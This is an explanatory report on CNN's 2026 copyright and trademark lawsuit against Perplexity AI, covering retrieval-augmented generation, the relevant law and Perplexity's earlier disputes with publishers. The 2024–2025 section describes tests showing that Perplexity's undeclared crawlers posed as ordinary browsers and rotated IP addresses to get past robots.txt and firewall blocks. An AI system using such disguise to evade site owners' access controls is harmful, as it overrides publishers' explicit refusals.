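# CNN's 2026 copyright lawsuit against Perplexity AI

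## The parties, the technology and the law

*Cable News Network v. Perplexity AI* is a copyright and trademark lawsuit in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, the federal court in Manhattan. The American news network CNN filed it on 28 May 2026 against Perplexity AI, a San Francisco company whose main product answers questions with text that an AI system writes from web pages. CNN's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Perplexity copied more than 17,000 CNN stories, videos, images and other works to power its products, and that it misused CNN's trademarks. CNN wants damages, a permanent injunction and a jury trial. Perplexity responded on 21 August 2026 with its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2026), which asks the court to dismiss four of the five counts. Perplexity disputes the remaining one, Count I, but does not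 seek its dismissal at this stage. No ruling on the motion had been reported as of early December 2026.

### The two companies

CNN began broadcasting in 1980 as the first 24-hour cable news network. It has about 3,500 employees and 36 bureaus, and Warner Bros. Discovery was its ultimate parent when it sued. The website matters more to this dispute than the television channel. CNN says its digital platforms routinely draw more than 150 million unique visitors a month worldwide and averaged 94 million a month in the United States in 2025. It introduced a paid subscription to its online articles in 2024 and added streaming video a year later. It now sells both with its live channels as All Access.

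Online, CNN earns money from subscribers, advertisers and companies that license its material. The first two sources depend on readers visiting CNN's own pages. The network lets ordinary search engines list its stories because the links send readers to its site, whereas an answer that makes the visit unnecessary does not. But CNN does not object in principle to dealing with AI companies. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) names it among the latest publishers to sign an AI deal with Google.

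Perplexity was founded in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *NYT, Chicago Tribune Sue Perplexity AI as Copyright War Rages On* (2025) describes it as one of the fastest-growing AI startups and a direct challenger to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Perplexity calls its product an "answer engine" because it answers questions in writing, with links to sources, while a traditional search engine returns only links. The product has a free version and paid plans for individuals and businesses. Perplexity also sells an API that lets other companies' software use its search results and answers, and it offers a web browser, Comet, with a built-in AI assistant. Comet Plus is a paid bundle that gives Comet users access to publishers' content.

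The available figures on Perplexity's size are all about a year old or more. CNN cites a valuation of $20 billion, which the press reported in August 2025, and an estimate of about 22 million active users from November 2025. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's co-founder and chief executive, said it handled 780 million queries in May 2025, or roughly 175 million a week. CNN also cites a press report that Perplexity spent $48 million on cloud services in 2024 and paid the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI $8 million to use their models, and its lawyers add that CNN received nothing.

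### From a news story to an answer

In late May 2026, CNN ran a story about an overheating tank of toxic chemicals in Orange County, California, and the 50,000 residents ordered to evacuate. Suppose a Perplexity user asks that week why so many people there have had to leave their homes. The reply comes from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM on its own has no information about events later than its training texts. Perplexity addresses this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which its software fetches documents relevant to the question and gives the LLM both the question and the documents. CNN's text may be copied at several points in this process, and the legal claims concern different points.

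The process starts with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their contents. Perplexity operates two under declared names. PerplexityBot collects pages before users ask questions, while Perplexity-User fetches a page when Perplexity needs it to answer a question. A crawler sends CNN's server much the same request that a reader's browser sends, and the server returns the page, giving the crawler's operator a copy. CNN alleges that Perplexity also obtains CNN stories from crawlers and databases that other companies run.

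Website owners have two main ways to turn crawlers away. One is robots.txt, a file in which the owner asks crawlers not to visit some or all of the site, but which a crawler can ignore. The other is a firewall, which blocks only the visitors it can recognise, typically by the name a program gives or its internet address. A crawler may get through if it poses as an ordinary browser and uses an address nobody has linked to its owner. CNN states that it blocked Perplexity's crawler, PerplexityBot, and alleges that Perplexity went on using its content anyway. Perplexity states in its documentation that another of its programs, Perplexity-User, "generally ignores robots.txt rules".

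The pages that PerplexityBot gathers go into a search index, a searchable database from which Perplexity retrieves documents. Perplexity has said the index covers hundreds of billions of web pages, and Srinivas said in 2023 that the company renewed its material about every few hours. If the index holds the text of the evacuation story, that is a second copy, and it could be a lasting one. Count I, the input claim, is mainly about this copy. It is still unclear exactly what Perplexity keeps of each page and for how long. CNN alleges that Perplexity stores the text "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that a plaintiff believes something but cannot yet show it at first hand.

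When a user asks a question, Perplexity's software interprets it, searches the existing index and ranks the results. Srinivas has described a "trust map" of the web that favours reliable news sites, and a procedure that picks out relevant documents and then relevant paragraphs within each. If the software fetches a page live instead, Perplexity-User makes a fresh copy of it. Perplexity describes all this as live internet search. That phrase is fair about the speed but slightly misleading about the order of events, because by the company's own account the system searches "a database of billions of webpages", which must have been added before the question arrived.

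The software then adds the selected passages to the user's question and sends both to an LLM, which may be one of Perplexity's own Sonar models or a model from another company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The resulting prompt is much longer than what the user typed and may include parts of CNN's story word for word. This is a further copy, even if it exists only until the model finishes its reply. CNN's input claim covers this copy too, since CNN objects to Perplexity both storing its works and feeding them to LLMs.

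In the last step, the LLM writes the answer. Srinivas has summed up the company's principle as "you're not supposed to say anything that you don't retrieve". This is meant to keep the LLM from making things up, but it also ties the answer closely to its sources. With CNN's paragraphs in the prompt, a model can restate the facts in new words, paraphrase the original sentence by sentence, or repeat it verbatim, all without having memorised anything. CNN alleges that Perplexity's answers range from summaries to verbatim copies of whole articles, and gives seven articles as examples. Counts II and III concern these outputs. Perplexity's Search API, which costs $5 per thousand requests, appears to skip the writing step. It delivers ranked search results to a customer's software, so any CNN text in them would come more or less straight from the index.

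Perplexity stresses that no person takes part in any of this after the user enters a prompt. This matters legally because the company's main defence against Count II is that the user, not Perplexity, makes any copy the answer contains.

### Training and retrieval

CNN's lawsuit is not a dispute over AI training, although press reports often describe similar lawsuits that way. For example, Bloomberg Law used the headline *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) for its report on a case that the publishers of The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post brought against Perplexity.

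A developer trains an LLM by running enormous quantities of text through it and gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. The final numbers encode patterns of language, a good deal of information and sometimes whole passages, and the model can run without the source documents. Retrieval leaves those numbers unchanged. It adds the text of a news story to the prompt for a single answer, and must add it again the next time somebody asks. CNN's complaint is about Perplexity's ongoing use of its stories, whereas a publisher that objects to training is complaining about how a company built its model.

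None of the five counts concerns the training of a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of LLM on which companies build their products. Perplexity maintains that its crawlers are "not used to crawl content for AI foundation models". CNN quotes this without contesting it, and replies that the crawlers gather material for answers all the same. The nearest the complaint comes to training is a passage on Sonar. Perplexity built that model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further to make its answers more factual and readable. CNN describes this work but does not allege that its own articles went into it. (Its lawyers do add to the confusion at one point, where they call RAG a framework that can "train AI to have the context" it needs.)

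The difference has legal consequences, because most of the prominent American cases are about training. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), a law firm's overview, refers to dozens of suits over the training and development of AI models, and treats whether unlicensed training is lawful as their central issue. Judge Sidney Stein, in the same Manhattan court, is hearing a closely watched group of these suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 6 November 2026 he allowed outside parties to file 56 briefs, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft argue in those suits that their models "learn" from works rather than reproducing them.

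Perplexity cannot simply rely on that argument, because a database that stores the text of web pages does reproduce them, and so does an answer that repeats a paragraph. The company will need to show that this copying is itself lawful. A victory for OpenAI would probably help Perplexity less than the headlines suggest, though the court's view of the harm to publishers' markets could well apply to both cases.

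### What copyright and trademark law protect

US copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts expressed, a rule that the Supreme Court expressly applied to the "news of the day" in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991). Anyone may therefore repeat that 50,000 people in Orange County were under an evacuation order, even if CNN's reporters spent a lot of effort and money establishing it, but copyright does protect the sentences in which they reported it. Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* quotes a statement that Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer wrote when the suit became public, "You can't copyright facts." That is correct as a statement of law, but it does not answer an allegation that Perplexity copied CNN's prose.

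To win on infringement, a plaintiff must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. News stories mix facts with expression, so a court must set the facts aside and decide whether the remaining expression is substantially similar to the alleged copy. This is easier to decide for a word-for-word copy than for a loose summary.

Two of a copyright owner's exclusive rights are central here, the right to reproduce the work and the right to adapt it into derivative works, such as translations and abridgements. CNN bases Count I on the right to reproduce. For Count II, which concerns Perplexity's answers, it cites only the right to adapt. That right fits summaries, but it is an odd basis for a claim over the verbatim copies that make up CNN's most striking examples. Perplexity does not address this in its motion.

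Copyright law also distinguishes direct infringement from secondary liability, which is responsibility for infringement by others. A direct infringer makes the copy itself, and courts in New York require volitional conduct, meaning the act that causes the copy to be made. Secondary liability can be contributory or vicarious. A company is liable for contributory infringement if it intends people to use its service to infringe; since the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony*, knowing that they do so is not enough. A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it. CNN pleads both forms in Count III as a fallback, in case the court decides that Perplexity's users make the copies.

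Even a proven copy may be lawful. Fair use, in Section 107 of the Copyright Act, permits some unlicensed copying, and courts judge it by four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- the amount and substantiality of the portion used
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value

The last of these generally carries the most weight, as Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* notes. Perplexity does not argue copyright fair use in its August motion. The defence usually requires evidence about markets and how a product works, and the company has said it wants to contest all of CNN's claims "on a full factual record".

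CNN brings its trademark claims, Counts IV and V, under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. A trademark is a name or sign that identifies whose product something is. CNN's registered marks, which include the letters "CNN", give it no rights over the content of its stories. They do let it act against uses that are likely to confuse people about where a product comes from, or about whether CNN sponsors or endorses it. A famous mark is also protected against dilution, which does not require confusion. Dilution can occur through blurring, which makes the mark less distinctive, or tarnishment, which damages its reputation by associating it with something shoddy. Under the doctrine of nominative fair use, anyone may use a trademark to name its owner's product, as long as they do not suggest an endorsement. Without this doctrine, an answer engine could hardly credit a story to CNN.

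### What the pending motion can decide

To decide a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts CNN alleges are true, draws reasonable inferences in its favour, and asks whether they support a plausible legal claim, without weighing evidence. Conclusions without supporting facts are not enough. If CNN claims that Perplexity encourages infringement, for example, it must allege things Perplexity did or said from which a court could infer that. A ruling for CNN would let it try to prove its claims, but would not establish that Perplexity had infringed. Some claims could end for good if Perplexity won, though judges often let a plaintiff revise and refile a complaint.

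The judge will have seen much of this before. The docket number of CNN's case includes the initials LAP, which identify the judge in charge. The same initials appear in the docket numbers on Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), which the company filed in April against The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune. Count I goes forward regardless of the outcome on Counts II to V, which gives CNN the right to demand documents and testimony about the contents of Perplexity's index, which only Perplexity currently knows.

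## Perplexity's earlier disputes with publishers, 2024 and 2025

Website owners and reporters were testing how Perplexity collects web pages two years before CNN sued. They could not look inside the company's index, so they closed a site to Perplexity's crawlers, asked Perplexity about the site, and checked the server's log to see what had visited it.

### Unlisted visitors in June 2024

The developer Robb Knight had for some months used robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay off his website. In June 2024 he added a server rule that returned an error page to any visitor identifying itself as a listed crawler. He described the rule in a post and then asked Perplexity what the post was about. According to Knight, quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2024), Perplexity replied with "a perfect summary" that included details it could not have guessed. The software that fetched the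 page had identified itself as Google Chrome on Windows 10, so Knight's rule did not block it. The request apparently came from an internet address outside Perplexity's published ranges.

Knight installed the same block for MacStories, a site about Apple products. MacStories' *Wired Confirms Perplexity Is Bypassing Efforts by Websites* reports that the block stopped OpenAI but not Perplexity.

Dhruv Mehrotra and Tim Marchman, two reporters at the technology magazine WIRED who were already investigating Perplexity, found an unlisted IP address in the logs of Condé Nast, WIRED's owner. According to the passages that MacStories quotes, a machine using it had visited the company's websites at least 822 times in three months. A Condé Nast engineer called that a "massive undercount", because the company keeps only a fraction of its logs. To identify the address's owner, the reporters put up a new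 website and asked Perplexity to summarise it. The same address appeared in the new site's log immediately afterwards. WIRED concluded that Perplexity almost certainly operated the machine, which was hosted on an Amazon server. That week Perplexity removed the reference to its public list of IP addresses from its documentation.

WIRED also found that Perplexity's links sent 1,265 visits to wired.com in May 2024, and that the article that gained most from them received 17 views. MacStories compared the total with an outside estimate of more than 20 million page views for the site that month and calculated a share of 0.006%. The comparison is rough, but no reasonable correction would make the share large. The small share supports the publishers' complaint that a link under an answer is poor compensation for the answer.

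Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, at first accused the reporters of "a deep and fundamental misunderstanding" of both his company and the internet. Gizmodo's *Perplexity Is Reportedly Letting Its AI Break a Basic Rule* notes that he did not directly dispute their findings. He later said in a telephone interview for Fast Company Middle East's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas responds to plagiarism and infringement accusations* that Perplexity also relied on other companies' crawlers. He said the one WIRED had spotted belonged to a supplier he could not name because of a confidentiality agreement. Asked whether Perplexity had told the supplier to stop crawling WIRED, he answered, "It's complicated." He added that the robots.txt standard is "not a legal framework".

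The last point is right in the narrow sense that robots.txt is a request. The supplier explanation may also be true, and neither test rules it out. But a machine that visits a brand-new website moments after someone asks Perplexity about the site is doing so for Perplexity, even if a supplier owns the machine.

A month later, Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, told the trade publication Press Gazette that the company had changed its practice and now never added "any partial or full text from a disallowed robots.txt site" to its index, even when the text came through somebody else's crawler. He said the index might still hold a summary of such a page (Tobitt, 2024, *Perplexity to share ad revenue with signed-up publishers after flurry of criticism*), but he did not explain who or what would read the page to summarise it. The promise matters to CNN's case because it is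 definite enough to test in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. If CNN's robots.txt file disallowed Perplexity and the company kept to its policy, the index should contain no text that a crawler took from CNN's site after mid-2024.

### Cloudflare's test in August 2025

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for millions of sites, published a more systematic test on 4 August 2025. Some of its customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and set firewall rules against both of its declared crawlers. They complained that Perplexity could still access their content, even though they could see the firewall blocking its bots.

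Corral, Singhal and colleagues report in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Cloudflare next bought several new domains, which no search engine had indexed and no public page linked to. Each had a robots.txt file that disallowed all automated visitors and a firewall rule that blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When the team asked Perplexity about the domains, it gave detailed information about their contents.

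According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a second, undeclared crawler visited the site and identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. It used IP addresses outside Perplexity's official range and switched addresses and networks when it was blocked. Cloudflare looked for the same pattern in its customers' traffic and attributed 20 to 25 million requests a day to the declared Perplexity-User and 3 to 6 million to the undeclared crawler, across tens of thousands of domains. When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared crawler too, Perplexity answered using other websites, but its answers were less specific.

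The team ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped. When the team replaced the prohibition with a block page, the crawler stopped again, and no other crawler came in its place. The comparison shows that a company can run such a product without working around a website's refusal to be crawled. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic for its customers.

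Perplexity's response, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), makes two arguments. The first is that Cloudflare wrongly attributed to Perplexity 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that runs web browsers in the cloud for many clients. Perplexity says it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, for "highly specialized tasks", which is less than a sixtieth of Cloudflare's lowest estimate.

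Outsiders cannot settle the dispute over the volume of traffic, because Cloudflare did not publish in detail the machine learning and network signals it used to identify it. Cloudflare also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells protection against bots and had launched new controls on AI crawlers a month earlier. The test domains are stronger evidence, because nobody else had a reason to visit them and their contents appeared in Perplexity's answers. Even if BrowserBase's machines fetched those pages, they did so for Perplexity, which concedes that it uses the service.

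Perplexity also argues that fetching a page for a user is not crawling, because the assistant visits the page only when a person has just asked a question that the page might answer. It compares this to a human assistant looking something up. It points out that Google also exempts user-triggered fetches from robots.txt, and it states that its own user-driven agents neither store the pages nor train models on them.

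Perplexity's argument has some merit, since a reader may ask a browser to open a page and it is not obvious why the reader may not ask an assistant to do the same. But the argument defends Perplexity-User, which identifies itself, and Cloudflare mainly objected to traffic that did not. The argument also leaves out Perplexity's search index. The company's statement that the AI does not have the answer "sitting in a database somewhere" applies only to the pages it fetches live.

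### What the tests mean for CNN

These tests show that in 2024 and 2025, blocking Perplexity's declared crawlers did not reliably keep a site's content out of Perplexity's answers. That makes CNN's allegation more believable, but none of the tests examined CNN's website, and only CNN's server logs and Perplexity's internal records can show what happened there. If CNN blocked only PerplexityBot, Perplexity-User could have fetched its pages without a disguise.

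Knight, WIRED and Cloudflare each prompted the visits in their tests by asking Perplexity a question, so what they observed fits live fetching at least as well as index building. Cloudflare's finding about vaguer answers also suggests that Perplexity can learn about a story from another site. CNN licenses its material to other companies and alleges that Perplexity takes CNN stories from third-party platforms, so an accurate answer about a CNN report does not prove that Perplexity visited CNN's site.

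For copyright purposes, it may not matter much whether Perplexity's crawler evaded a firewall or met no barrier, because an unlicensed copy of a CNN article can infringe either way. Evasion would bear mainly on whether the infringement was wilful, and wilfulness raises the damages a court can award.

### The Publishers' Program

The June 2024 dispute concerned what Perplexity published as well as its crawling. Perplexity had just introduced Pages, a tool that turns answers into article-like pages. One page retold a Forbes investigation into former Google head Eric Schmidt's secretive drone project. Randall Lane, Forbes' chief content officer, found "eerily similar wording" in it, some passages copied outright, and an illustration from an earlier Forbes story. The page mentioned Forbes only in small source icons. Perplexity sent users a notification promoting the page and made an AI-voiced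 podcast from it. After Forbes complained, Perplexity added the attribution to the text. Forbes and Condé Nast sent Perplexity legal letters, though neither is a plaintiff in the New York suits.

Perplexity announced its Publishers' Program on 30 July. Shevelenko told Tobitt that the company had been preparing it since the start of the year and that the criticism had delayed its launch from June. The first partners were Time, Der Spiegel, Fortune, Entrepreneur, The Texas Tribune and Automattic, which owns WordPress.com.

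The money was to come from advertising that Perplexity had not yet started to sell. Perplexity suggests follow-up questions below each answer, and companies would be able to pay to add their own. Perplexity would earn revenue each time it displayed a paid question, and would give a share to any publisher whose content the answer referred to. VentureBeat (2024) described the share as a flat percentage, and a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles described it only as "double-digit". Partners also received free use of Perplexity's API to build answer engines for their own sites, a year of its business product for all staff, and access to a service that shows which of their articles appear in answers that earn money.

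Under an ordinary licence, a publisher would get a fee for the use of its archive. Here, a story could sit in the index for months, or inform answers that carried no advertising, and earn its publisher nothing. Shevelenko made the case for joining by saying "it's letting us know your address so we can send you cheques". He also maintained that Perplexity was within fair use, so in the company's view it did not need the publishers' permission and was paying for goodwill and a healthy supply of journalism. He described news as "an incredibly rich source of facts" for people with specific questions and said Perplexity saw no sign that it was taking readers from publishers. WIRED's referral figures do not directly contradict him, because they cannot show how many readers stayed away.

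More than a dozen additional publishers joined the programme in December 2024, including the Los Angeles Times, The Independent, Lee Enterprises and Prisa Media. By August 2025 it had dozens of partners, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025). Perplexity was then adding a second arrangement, under which publishers would share 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription. Each publisher's share would depend on the traffic its content drew in the Comet browser and through the browser's assistant.

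### Dow Jones and the New York Post

Dow Jones and NYP Holdings, the News Corp companies that publish The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, sued Perplexity on 21 October 2024. Their suit was the oldest of the five pending against Perplexity in Manhattan when CNN filed its own, and it set the pattern for most of the others. *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Failla, 2025), the judge's opinion in the case, summarises the claims. The publishers allege that Perplexity copied their articles into its index, that its answers reproduce or paraphrase them, and that it attributes invented text to their newspapers, which they say violates their trademarks. Their examples include a New York Post article that Perplexity produced in full when a paying user asked for it. They also emphasised "Skip the Links", a slogan Perplexity had used to advertise itself.

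Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case or send it to Northern California. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused on 21 August 2025, in a 61-page opinion that CNN relies on.

Most of Judge Failla's ruling concerns personal jurisdiction, meaning the court's power over a defendant from another state. Perplexity is a Delaware company with headquarters in San Francisco, so the publishers had to show a connection between their claims and its business in New York. Perplexity argued that most of the engineers who work on its index are in San Francisco, that its servers are in Virginia, and that the publishers had not shown a single New York user receiving their articles. Failla considered Perplexity's contacts with New York as a whole. The company had registered to do business there, rented an office, and employed its chief strategy officer and some engineers in the state. It had also courted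 local users, including with a web page called "Discover New York with Perplexity". Failla found that the copies in the index were sufficiently connected to these activities because Perplexity used them to produce the answers on its website, which New York staff helped to maintain.

Failla also found a basis for jurisdiction in where the harm occurred. New York's highest court had ruled in 2011 that a New York publisher is injured in the state when someone puts its books online for anyone to read free. She thought the allegations against Perplexity were closer to that case than to later ones in which a copyright owner had only lost a licence fee. Perplexity also argued that it was an early-stage startup with limited resources, but this did not persuade her, given the publishers' allegation that it had recently raised $500 million at a valuation of $9 billion.

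*Dow Jones & Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that venue, the question of which federal district may hear a case, followed from jurisdiction. On the request for a transfer, Failla accepted that the relevant events had happened mostly in California but gave more weight to the publishers' choice of their home court. Perplexity also argued that the publishers had accepted its terms of service, which send disputes to California, by using the product to generate their examples. Failla answered that they had used it to investigate a possible infringement and were not users in the general sense. That reasoning helps any publisher that bases a complaint on Perplexity's answers.

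Failla did not decide whether Perplexity had infringed anything. Only one part of the motion attacked the substance of the complaint, and it asked her to remove ten works. A copyright owner must register an American work before suing over it. The publishers had registered 326 works before filing the original complaint, and these ten after filing it but before amending it. Failla kept the ten in, partly because removing them would only have led the publishers to file a second suit and combine it with the first.

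CNN tells the court that Failla "denied in full" Perplexity's motion, and lists failure to state a claim among the grounds she rejected, along with jurisdiction and venue. The wording is defensible, and CNN uses it while arguing about jurisdiction, where the ruling does help it. But it could easily lead a reader to think that Failla had tested the infringement claims and found them sound. Perplexity had not asked her to do that, and she did not. She took the publishers' allegations as true to decide where they could sue. Her decision also does not bind the judge in CNN's case. Perplexity's August 2026 motion leaves CNN's Count I in place, so it is not an attempt to get the whole case out of New York.

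The Dow Jones suit has since reached the evidence-gathering stage, so it is the case to follow for evidence of how the product works. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026* (2026), a post on a blog about AI copyright cases, gives deadlines of 20 July 2026 for fact evidence and 19 October for expert evidence. In April a Manhattan federal judge ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of user logs and rejected its objection that this would be too burdensome, according to Law360's running page on the case, *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2024). The logs could show how often Perplexity gives long passages of an article to ordinary users, rather than to lawyers trying to obtain them.

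### Britannica and Merriam-Webster

Encyclopædia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity on 10 September 2025. Their suit extended the dispute from news to reference works, which people consult for the kind of short factual answer that Perplexity gives. Encyclopædia Britannica (2025) reports more than a billion sessions on britannica.com in 2024 and accuses Perplexity of "cannibalizing" that traffic. Perplexity may replace visits to an encyclopedia more readily than visits to a newspaper, since a reader who has learned the date of a battle has little reason to click through to the source. But much of what such a reader learns is fact, which copyright does not protect.

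Britannica's complaint divides the copying more finely than Dow Jones's did, treating the crawling of the websites, the copying of relevant articles into the model's prompt, and the answers as three separate infringements. Its trademark theory covers omissions as well as invented text. It alleges that Perplexity leaves out parts of an article without saying so and shows the truncated version beside Britannica's name, misleading users about what Britannica wrote. CNN later adopted this theory and some of the complaint's wording, including a sentence on "verbatim or near-verbatim reproductions, summaries, or abridgements". Britannica's case was still pending when CNN sued in May 2026.

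### Reddit

Reddit, the discussion site, sued Perplexity in October 2025 in a case whose first-named defendant is SerpApi, a company that sells data collected from search results. Reddit alleges, in essence, that such companies harvested its posts from Google's results and that Perplexity was a customer. Bloomberg Law reports that Reddit bases its claims on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 statute that, among other things, forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

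Reddit's users generally keep the copyright in what they write, so Reddit would struggle to bring an ordinary infringement claim over their posts. Under the 1998 act, however, it can object to how somebody gained access. Reddit is therefore asking a court to rule that something close to what Knight and Cloudflare described is illegal. CNN makes no such claim, though it alleges that Perplexity ignored its block. Reddit's suit was also pending in May 2026.

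Perplexity's head of legal, Nathan Barksdale, has complained that critics look at AI "like it's just one thing". Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity AI Top Lawyer Bristles at Reddit, Amazon Litigation* reports that he responds to copyright claims by explaining to potential plaintiffs how the product works. This approach did not satisfy the next two newspapers to object.

### The Chicago Tribune and The New York Times

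The Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity on 4 December 2025, and The New York Times did so the next day. Both allege copyright and trademark infringement, making claims similar to those Dow Jones had made earlier. The Times was already suing OpenAI.

These two suits matter to CNN because of how the court handled them. Failla declined to treat either as related to the Dow Jones case, Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported, so they went to other judges. The Times case started with Judge Vernon Broderick, but both are now before Judge Loretta Preska, who also has CNN's case. As a result, judges in the same court may answer the same questions about the same product differently.

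Perplexity also first developed the arguments it now uses against CNN in these suits. Its combined motion of April 2026 sought to dismiss the claims over its answers, arguing that the newspapers had shown no infringing output for "nearly every asserted copyright", according to MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims* (2026). The newspapers replied in May that Perplexity could not blame users for the output of a system it had built, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Preska's ruling on that motion would be the best available indication of how she will rule in CNN's case.

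### The Japanese newspapers

Japanese newspapers have also sued Perplexity. In August 2025, Nikkei, which owns the Financial Times, and the Asahi Shimbun filed a joint suit, and the Yomiuri Shimbun filed its own. Fortune (2025) reports that Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun accuse Perplexity of copying and storing their articles, ignoring robots.txt, and "free riding" on their journalists' work. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt files. These suits differ from the earlier disputes mainly in being filed in Japan, where copyright law has specific exceptions but no general fair use defence. A ruling in Tokyo would therefore give an American court little guidance on whether Perplexity may copy CNN's work.

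## The failed licensing deal between CNN and Perplexity, October to December 2025

CNN was negotiating with Perplexity in the autumn of 2025, while Dow Jones and Britannica were already suing the company. CNN and Perplexity agreed on preliminary terms for CNN to join Comet Plus, but ended the agreement less than eight weeks later.

### What Comet Plus offered publishers

Shortly before Perplexity announced Comet Plus in August 2025, Srinivas described a similar idea in an interview on the podcast Hard Fork, which CNN quotes. He compared it to Apple's news service, but said users could "have AIs also read those articles".

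*Perplexity launches AI subscription revenue-share scheme for publishers* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that subscribers and their AI assistants could open the participating publishers' paywalled articles, and that the assistants could use them to answer questions or carry out tasks. Anyone who already paid for Perplexity's Pro or Max plan got the bundle at no extra cost.

Three kinds of use earned a publisher money, according to Digiday's *How Perplexity's new revenue model works*:

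- a person visited the publisher's site in Comet
- Perplexity cited the publisher's content when it answered a search in Comet
- Comet's assistant used the content to complete a task, for example by scanning a user's calendar and suggesting articles for the day

At the 80% rate, publishers shared $4 a month from each $5 subscription. Perplexity also contributed $5 from every Pro and Max subscription. Axios reported that it set aside $42.5 million for early partners to get the scheme started. About 885,000 people would have to buy the $5 subscription for a year to generate that much for publishers. Perplexity would not tell Digiday how many people used Comet a month after its launch.

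On paper, this offer was better than the 2024 advertising programme because it also paid for visits and for the assistant's work, and its initial funding was already available. Jessica Chan, Perplexity's head of publisher partnerships, told Digiday that the older programme had sent out payments but the total was "not a humongous number yet". She thought publishers could make "millions" from the new one, though they would have found that forecast hard to check. Chan criticised Apple News for giving publishers little visibility into how it split revenue, but when Digiday asked whether Perplexity would weight the three kinds of use differently, she indicated only that it would and kept the details for partners.

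### From term sheet to demand letter

CNN and Perplexity negotiated a term sheet, an outline of a deal's main points. It took effect on 1 October 2025 and gave them sixty days to finish the full contract. According to CNN, part of the deal would have let Perplexity pay to use CNN's paywalled content for Comet Plus subscribers.

Perplexity publicised the partnership without waiting for the contract. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Makes AI-Powered Browser Available to All at No Cost* dates the blog post naming the first partners to 1 October, the day the term sheet took effect. CNN dates the announcement to 2 October, when Srinivas promoted the scheme at a launch event. The other partners were Fortune, the Los Angeles Times, The Washington Post, Le Monde, Le Figaro and Condé Nast, which had sent Perplexity a legal letter the year before. Perplexity made Comet free to everyone at the same time, so the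 announcement naming CNN coincided with the browser's biggest launch to date. Tobitt noted that CNN had not previously signed a licensing deal with any AI company.

The companies never completed the contract. CNN says they could not agree on "multiple issues" but names only one, which is how far Perplexity could use CNN content in its answers. PPC Land's *CNN sues Perplexity for copying 17,000 works in landmark AI copyright case* (2026) calls this the primary cause, but CNN does not rank the issues.

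Answers would understandably be a sticking point. Condé Nast said Comet Plus subscribers would see "AI answers informed by" its journalism, so answers were part of what Perplexity was selling. CNN says it licenses its work only on narrow terms that control how, where and for how long the material appears, and that even its licensees may not scrape its websites. A detailed answer based on a CNN article would have earned the network a share of the pool, but it might also have kept a reader from visiting CNN's site or subscribing.

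The two sides agreed to end the term sheet effective 24 November, six days before the sixty-day period ran out. On 10 December, five days after The New York Times sued Perplexity, CNN wrote to Nathan Barksdale, Perplexity's head of legal. CNN demanded that the company "immediately cease and desist" from any unauthorised use of its content or trademarks, and threatened legal action. CNN says Perplexity never replied and carried on as before. CNN sued five and a half months after sending the letter.

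Outsiders can confirm only part of this account. The launch and the list of partners were public, and Perplexity accepts in its motion to dismiss that the companies had an agreement and terminated it. The letter, the lack of a reply and the reasons for the breakdown are known only from CNN. Perplexity had little reason to dispute them in a motion that takes CNN's factual claims as true.

CNN did not attach the term sheet to its complaint, whose exhibits list CNN's works and trademarks. It is therefore unknown how much Perplexity would have paid CNN, or whether Perplexity could use any CNN content while the lawyers worked on the contract.

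### What Perplexity knew

CNN argues that the negotiations and the letter put Perplexity on notice that it had no permission. A copyright owner does not have to prove that a direct infringer knew it lacked permission, so knowledge matters mainly to whether the infringement was wilful.

The letter is good evidence that Perplexity knew CNN objected. The seven articles CNN uses as examples all date from 2026, after both the termination and the letter, so Perplexity cannot say that it copied them under the term sheet. Knobbe Martens, an intellectual property law firm, says Perplexity has removed CNN from the list of launch partners in its blog post. If so, somebody at the company knew that the partnership was over.

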